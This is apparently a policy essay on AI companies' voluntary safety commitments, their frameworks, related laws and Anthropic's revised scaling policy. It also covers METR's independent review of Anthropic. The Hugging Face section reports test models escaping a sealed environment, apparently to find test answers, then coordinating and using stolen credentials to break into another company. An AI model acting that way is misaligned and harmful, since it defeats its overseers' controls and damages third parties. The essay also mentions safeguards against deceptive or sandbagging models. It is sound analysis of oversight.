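In 2023 leading AI developers made eight promises to the US government. NATO's staff checked the cyber pledge confidentially, but nobody was assigned to check these promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws covering the same subjects took effect.

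*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the public evidence that they had done what they promised. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and flaws, partly with outside experts ("red-teaming") | 35% |
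| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 55% |
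| Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 35% |

All eight commitments are promises to act. Some would leave obvious evidence, such as a published report or a cash reward for finding flaws. Others have no clear endpoint. For example, the companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children, but the three-page text contained no standard for how much of either would be enough.

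The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never surpassed those models had arguably promised very little. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the companies' own words wherever they could. They searched each company's reports, policies and blog posts up to 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and journalism. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

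The average company scored 53 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so this is among the more important promises. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 per cent in their abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Their results table gives 23 per cent because it credits Palantir with all three points, while the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

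The highest score is partly due to the scoring method. Half of the companies received full marks for labelling generated sound and images because they did not make models that produce either. This added four points, or 13 percentage points, to each company's overall score. The other eight companies still averaged 84 per cent on this commitment.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven in private. This matters most for weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three weight security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed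 more without much danger.

A point does not prove good conduct either, because the researchers credited a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The study also has no baseline, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. All 16 published what their models could do, as a company selling a model would do anyway. The early signatories may have scored higher because they had more time to comply, but Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. A company may score well because it promised what it was already doing, which is the same objection Downs and colleagues raised about high treaty compliance.

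Information sharing with government is the most likely case of new behaviour. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and they were the only signatories to earn the point for this. The institute did not exist when the two companies made their promises, so they could not already have been giving it access.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report within six months what they had done to meet each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic had come closest, with a web page showing what it had done for each commitment. Other companies' accounts were less convincing. Meta counted its public releases of information as information sharing, and Salesforce cited a reward programme for reporting flaws without saying whether it covered AI.

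### The promise not to build or release

The second set of promises went further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House promises and adds eight new ones. Signatories would:

1. assess the risks of their most capable models, including before deploying them
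2. set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable
3. explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
4. set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this
6. assign people and resources to carry it out
7. be open about how they were carrying it out
8. explain how outsiders take part in checking the company's risks and conduct

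The fourth contains the most demanding sentence in either set. Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Keeping this promise could mean giving up a product worth billions of dollars.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments may contribute "as appropriate". Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, though they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home government. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore raise it, explain why, and plausibly claim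 to have kept its commitments.

One Seoul promise was easy for anyone to check. Every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments had published safety policies, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

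| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

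None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a frontier safety policy, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. But some companies from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates had also failed to do so.

The timing suggests that the Seoul promise had a real effect. The idea of publishing a framework did not come from the summit, since the first one dates from September 2023, eight months earlier. But *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the February 2025 summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and an update from Google DeepMind, although no sanction was due that week. Companies may have been preparing for regulation, especially in Europe, but that would not explain why so many published just as the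 deadline arrived. The cyber agreements offer few cases in which a promise so clearly affected the timing of an action.

The deadline had much less influence after it passed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Nearly 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The index did not cover the other four companies in the last row of the table.

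Five of the seven signatories the index graded had published a framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not. Two non-signatories are too few to show that signing led companies to publish. Both are also Chinese, and Z.ai, a Chinese signatory, had not published a framework either, so national regulation or business culture could explain the difference equally well.

Missing the deadline had very few consequences for Mistral and Z.ai. Mistral received the lowest grade in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the ratings, Mistral objected to the method and did not defend the missing framework. It said the approach penalised companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some of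 the grades, but Mistral was already releasing open models when it signed in Seoul, and the commitments made no exception for them.

### Publishing a framework and following it

Publishing a safety framework fulfills one commitment, and the framework itself makes several more. The first check is whether it includes what the company agreed to put in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had neither, although it had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain.

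Even the frameworks with such conditions are often too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers accept is understandable in a young field, but they also found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

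The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar view six months later. They gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C-minus and xAI's a D. Few thresholds were quantitative. At OpenAI, leaders could override the internal safety group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind had the authority to stop a release, and xAI named nobody. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, as Axios notes, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded more generously. The shortage of quantitative thresholds and named decision-makers is easier to confirm, because the frameworks are public.

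Evidence that companies follow their frameworks comes mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their policies into practice, and the index lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. The reviewers found hardly any independent audits. Outside testers do examine some models, but the developer often pays them and can limit what they publish.

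A test can also come too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after a period of "broad internal use". The Seoul text calls for a risk assessment before deployment but doesn't specify whether letting thousands of employees use a model counts as deployment. If it doesn't, a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before assessing its risks and still keep the commitment.

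The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's change in February 2026 drew the most criticism. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause has some justification, since one careful company cannot prevent a danger that another is about to create. But every leading developer has competitors, so these conditions could release all of them from their pledges at once.

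### Late safety reports

Promises to publish a document on time have led to the clearest disputes, because an outsider needs only a calendar to spot a breach.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a draft framework to the Paris summit and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The date passed in May 2025 without one. The Midas Project, a small American group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed almost at once. xAI gave no public explanation at the time and published the finished framework on 20 August. Nobody penalised the company, though the criticism may have hurried it along. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found that nothing in xAI's framework connected its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

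Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, published a short safety report about three weeks later, and added more detail after that. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including tests by outsiders. The disagreement was partly over what counts as a release, because Google had described the first version as experimental.

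Google had a reasonable argument about the word "experimental", but members of the public were already using the model, and a report published afterwards could not help them decide whether to use it. The seventh Seoul commitment calls for openness but sets no date, so Google could claim that it had complied. The letter brought publicity but no formal inquiry, and the British government, which had helped organise the Seoul summit, had no procedure for ruling on the complaint.

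In both cases discovery and attribution were nearly certain, but the chance of a costly response was close to zero.

### How the frameworks entered law

Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a normal step toward regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and governments later based rules on those practices. A voluntary practice can have legal force even before a legislature acts, because courts judging negligence often consider what other companies in the industry normally do. A developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments might have to explain why it lacked precautions that most of its competitors had adopted.

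The move from voluntary commitments into law took less than two years for AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The requirement to comply is the important change because it makes it illegal for these developers to ignore their own frameworks, which in 2025 would only have broken a promise.

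According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Companies may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That is small next to the revenue from a leading model, but a court finding that a company had misled the public about safety could harm it more than the fine.

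The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. A vague framework carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one because it is harder to violate. A developer can also replace a demanding framework with an easier one and comply with that.

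No one routinely checks compliance with California's SB 53. A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a first step that lets companies design their own precautions while officials gather evidence about whether those precautions work. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation to provide the verification they think the law lacks.

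Other states have gone further than California on particular points. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to verification because it requires independent audits, but the audits will be less useful if the frameworks are vague.

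The EU's AI Act relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

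The code asks companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public has not seen. An unpublished framework would satisfy the regulator but would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the European Commission could not impose them on these developers until August 2026.

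None of these laws appears to have led to a public penalty so far. In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

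The ambiguity helps OpenAI's defence, which is uncomfortable because OpenAI wrote the wording itself. The accusation was still stronger than the ones against xAI and Google, because a state official could in principle demand the company's records and take it to court. No such case has become public. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised yearly reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to the National Law Review, and these may better show how often employees see a framework ignored.

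### The Hugging Face attack

The new duty to report incidents failed in its first major case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

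Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, announcing on 16 July that an automated intruder had carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (KQED). Governments took seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Attribution was faster here because the company responsible investigated and came forward, which a hostile state would have no reason to do.

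OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the attack to anyone. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers theft of a model, tampering with one, or loss of control over one, but only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The deception category comes closest to fitting, but the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the state laws arguably did not apply, and that any report they did require could have contained very little.

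OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute earlier in the year that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It disclosed the attack anyway, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if no victim had noticed.

After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier and broader bill (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also called on the companies to agree on a new safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety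 pact*). These lawmakers had just turned earlier voluntary promises into law, and they presumably asked for another voluntary agreement because it could be ready sooner than an amendment.

OpenAI also gave the best public example of a company pausing work on a model because of its framework. In August it announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model might carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. The company said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Fortune (2026)).

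If that account is accurate, a written rule delayed valuable work at one of the most competitive companies in the industry. But OpenAI decided for itself when Astra had crossed the threshold, which work to stop and when the controls were good enough to resume. It had another reason to be careful, since its models had broken into another company's servers weeks before.

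## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known promise of restraint in AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. This promise is unusually easy to track because both versions of the policy are public and outside evaluators have since spent weeks inside the company.

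### Thresholds, safeguards and a footnote

The policy's commitments were conditional. Each paired a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, with the safeguards Anthropic would need once a model reached it. Some safeguards were meant to prevent misuse and others to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would require.

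Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. But a footnote in the policy contained an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that every commitment in the policy was therefore conditional in principle.

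Anthropic has a fairly good record of taking the actions it promised. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy led it to develop them. In the same month, though, it made the standard easier to meet by amending a footnote so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

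In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

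| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise to stop |
| Safeguards for later models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which required a written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | One threshold, with a similar case recommended to the whole industry |
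| Plans for new safeguards | Little detail | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The existing ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. The Risk Reports cover the models Anthropic sells and some that only its staff can use. They must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, receives a nearly complete text, and may publish criticism of it.

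In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic keeps its promise to pause only for cases where rivals could not easily take advantage of a delay. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

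Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by July. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews, though the trust had not requested one by the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

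### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

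It had also proved hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

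Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any one company could implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

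The argument about competitors would have applied in 2023 too, since Anthropic had rivals then and wrote the footnote with them in mind. By the time it withdrew the promise, though, a pause might be necessary sooner and would set the company back more. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to drop the pause. Anthropic had handled doubtful cases by adding the safeguards anyway, which works as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome.

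Anthropic also gave a more persuasive reason, which Williams and Freund report. A company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a strong motive to decide that it has not reached it. Because Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself, the old policy could have made its risk assessments less honest.

### A constraint that nobody saw tested

A harsher view is that the promise was never a constraint, because Anthropic dropped it just as it was starting to bind. The timing gives this view some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for automated research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

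The obligation closest to applying, however, was fairly mild. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The more expensive obligations, such as protecting weights from hostile states, were further away, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep or break it.

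Many people had believed the pause commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Some lost trust in its other commitments when it withdrew this one. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered the withdrawal a smaller loss than others did. They still expected it to make the release of a dangerous model more likely. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been a scandal. If Anthropic instead acknowledged a high risk in a Risk Report and justified the release anyway, the release would probably attract much less attention.

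Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the new version. They thought a company that could not meet its own requirements had three options: pause and fall behind, use the footnote and argue that it added little to the danger, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last as the most honest. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress, and they thought it could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it released very capable models.

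The new promises of action have a reasonable early record. Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme for finding such flaws, a comparison Anthropic made itself.

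The old policy probably sped up the ASL-3 safeguards, much as the Seoul deadline sped up the publication of frameworks. There is no comparable evidence that the policy restrained Anthropic. The company lists better classifiers, imitation by other companies and influence on legislation among the policy's successes, but no model that it delayed or gave up.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

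METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before, on varying terms. In May 2026 it concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One problem was that the report used a staff survey whose sample and questions could reveal little about the overall risk. METR later reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage from the review. Anthropic removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the review relied only on the company's report.

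The next assessment was much more thorough. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and took no payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

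METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

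Those numbers mattered because of the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, one way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

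In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

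The public wording was defensible but understated how close to the threshold the company thought it might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, because much of the evidence of acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released.

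Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

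A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

This kind of access is partial verification. It provides the monitoring and technical analysis that the UN cyber norms lack, and METR, unlike NATO's reviewers, published its judgement. It can also produce evidence of restraint, because a company that delays training a model leaves records of how it used its computers, and evaluators inside the company could check them.

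But Anthropic invited the evaluators, decided what they could see and controlled which evidence they could publish. An arms inspector's rights come from an agreement, and the inspected state normally cannot end them just because a finding is embarrassing. METR's access also covered only one company, so it could not show Anthropic's rivals that they would all slow down together. Anthropic said it needed that assurance before it could promise to pause.

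### A threshold met and a voluntary delay

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

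METR's report may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to be candid about its risks. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the same filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The threshold closely resembles the higher of the two in the old policy, which Anthropic had also defined as two years of progress in one. Reaching that threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause, unless Anthropic invoked the footnote. Under the new policy, the company has to pursue its roadmap goals and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic may have been able to declare the threshold met partly because doing so no longer obliged it to stop. That would support its argument that the old policy discouraged candour, but it would also mean that the company became more candid by giving up its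 commitment to pause.

Anthropic did then hold back somewhat. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. It had paused the general release of new advanced models as well (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

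The old policy would have required a pause for this kind of preparation, which improved security and alignment, but nothing in the new policy appears to have required the delay. The appendix requires a delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Amodei described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If Amodei's account is right, the delay was a substantial competitive sacrifice. It also weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone, although six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

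*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues for a slower pace and for laws to enforce it. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic can shorten or skip the next one without breaking a promise. That gives competitors little to rely on when they decide whether to slow down too.

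### Secret breach and open revision

China did not admit that it had gone back to commercial cyber spying after its 2015 agreement with the United States. Anthropic, by contrast, published its new policy, explained it and kept the old versions on its website. Both promises failed, but in different ways that do different kinds of damage.

Anyone who secretly breaks a promise deceives those who still rely on it. A government might leave a network poorly defended, or a rival company might hold back a model, because it believes the other side is keeping its promise. If the breach is discovered, it casts doubt on the culprit's other promises. But the written promise still stands, and victims can cite it, as the EU did with the UN norms.

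An open revision misleads nobody about the current rules, and others can adjust, but it removes the standard that critics would have used. If Anthropic releases a model without adequate safeguards, critics can call the decision reckless but can no longer point to a general promise to pause. With that promise gone, the expected penalty for breaking it falls to nearly zero. Revision also spreads more easily than a breach, because other companies can cite it as a precedent without admitting wrongdoing. Williams and Freund worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reporting.

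Some published revisions attract little notice. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can replace scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that in August the company accepted that its models might give such groups significant help but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change to describe the danger more accurately, which may be true, and it published the change. Still, someone who heard only that the company had not crossed its threshold would have missed the most important fact, that the threshold had changed.

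A promise that its maker can revise at will is most useful when others get enough warning of a change to react. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust, and the company doesn't have to publish it until the day it takes effect.

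## Which lessons carry over to AI

The table compares the cyber promises with the AI companies' promises. The penalty column shows what followed a breach, or what the parties had reason to fear would follow.

| Promise | Parties | Restraint or action | Precision | Who could see a breach | Penalty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | All UN members | Both | Low | Victims and investigators, if they found the intrusion | Accusations and some sanctions | Common vocabulary, contact points and training, but no visible fall in attacks |
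| US–China agreement, 2015 | Two governments | Mainly restraint | Fairly high, except on what counts as security spying | Security firms working for victims | A threat of sanctions | Intrusions fell, mostly before the signing, and theft was serious again by 2018 |
| NATO pledge, 2016 | 28 allies | Action | Low in public | NATO's staff | Private pressure | Better defences, with several possible causes |
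| Paris Call, 2018 | 81 states, 706 companies and others | Mostly action | Very low | Hardly anyone | None | Working groups and a guide to protecting elections |
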